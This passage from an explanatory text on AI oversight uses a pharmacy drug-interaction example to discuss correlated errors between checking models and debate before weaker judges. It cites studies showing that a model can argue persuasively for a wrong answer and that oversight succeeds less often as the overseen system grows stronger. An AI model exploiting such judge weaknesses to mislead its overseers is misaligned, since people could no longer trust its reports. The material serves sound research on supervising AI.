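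*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving the rate at which each model accepts false claims lowers it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. In practice, mixing families reduced the false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it slightly increased them. An overseer choosing between a more accurate second model and one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's should usually choose the more accurate one.

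Disagreement between models is still useful. If a second model flags the combination as dangerous, the manager should phone the customer at once. If it also rates the combination safe, she should remember that both models may have learned the same mistake from the same websites.

### Debate before a weaker judge

The manager could have the models question each other instead of questioning them herself. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose when the opponent is equally capable. Researchers usually compare this method with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single model that may be arguing for the wrong answer.

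Early results depended on whether the debaters had information the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and the system marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The accuracy of AI judges, which were weaker models than the debaters, rose from 48% to 76%. Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate generally beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, but when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

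Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the manager's in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked members of the public about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", and recruited about half of them because they held a mistaken belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single AI adviser, accuracy was effectively unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

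That is a real improvement, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The judges' confidence helped to separate good verdicts from bad ones. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, judgments made with confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judgments were that confident. In the mock-juror experiments on opposing experts, a second expert sometimes just made people more sceptical of everyone. The debate judges had to choose a side, so general scepticism couldn't help them.

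AI judges did less well. Reading debates improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and a small open model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. AI judges did better in an earlier trial, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Debates about COVID-19 raised human accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than the humans (78.5% against 70.1%). So a company can't yet safely assume that a cheap model can replace its human judge, though a strong one may do well on some subjects.

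Debate also can't supply knowledge that neither debater has. Carro and colleagues cite a finding that it helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If both models have wrongly learned that simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe together, the one assigned to argue otherwise will have no good argument. Debaters may also become too capable for the judge to follow. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method worked less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

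The verified quotations were probably the most useful feature of Khan's experiment for the manager. She could have one model argue that the customer can take both medicines and another that he can't, and require each to quote the official leaflets. If the model arguing that he can't quotes the warning about clarithromycin and she finds it in the leaflet, she can phone the customer without deciding which model argued better.
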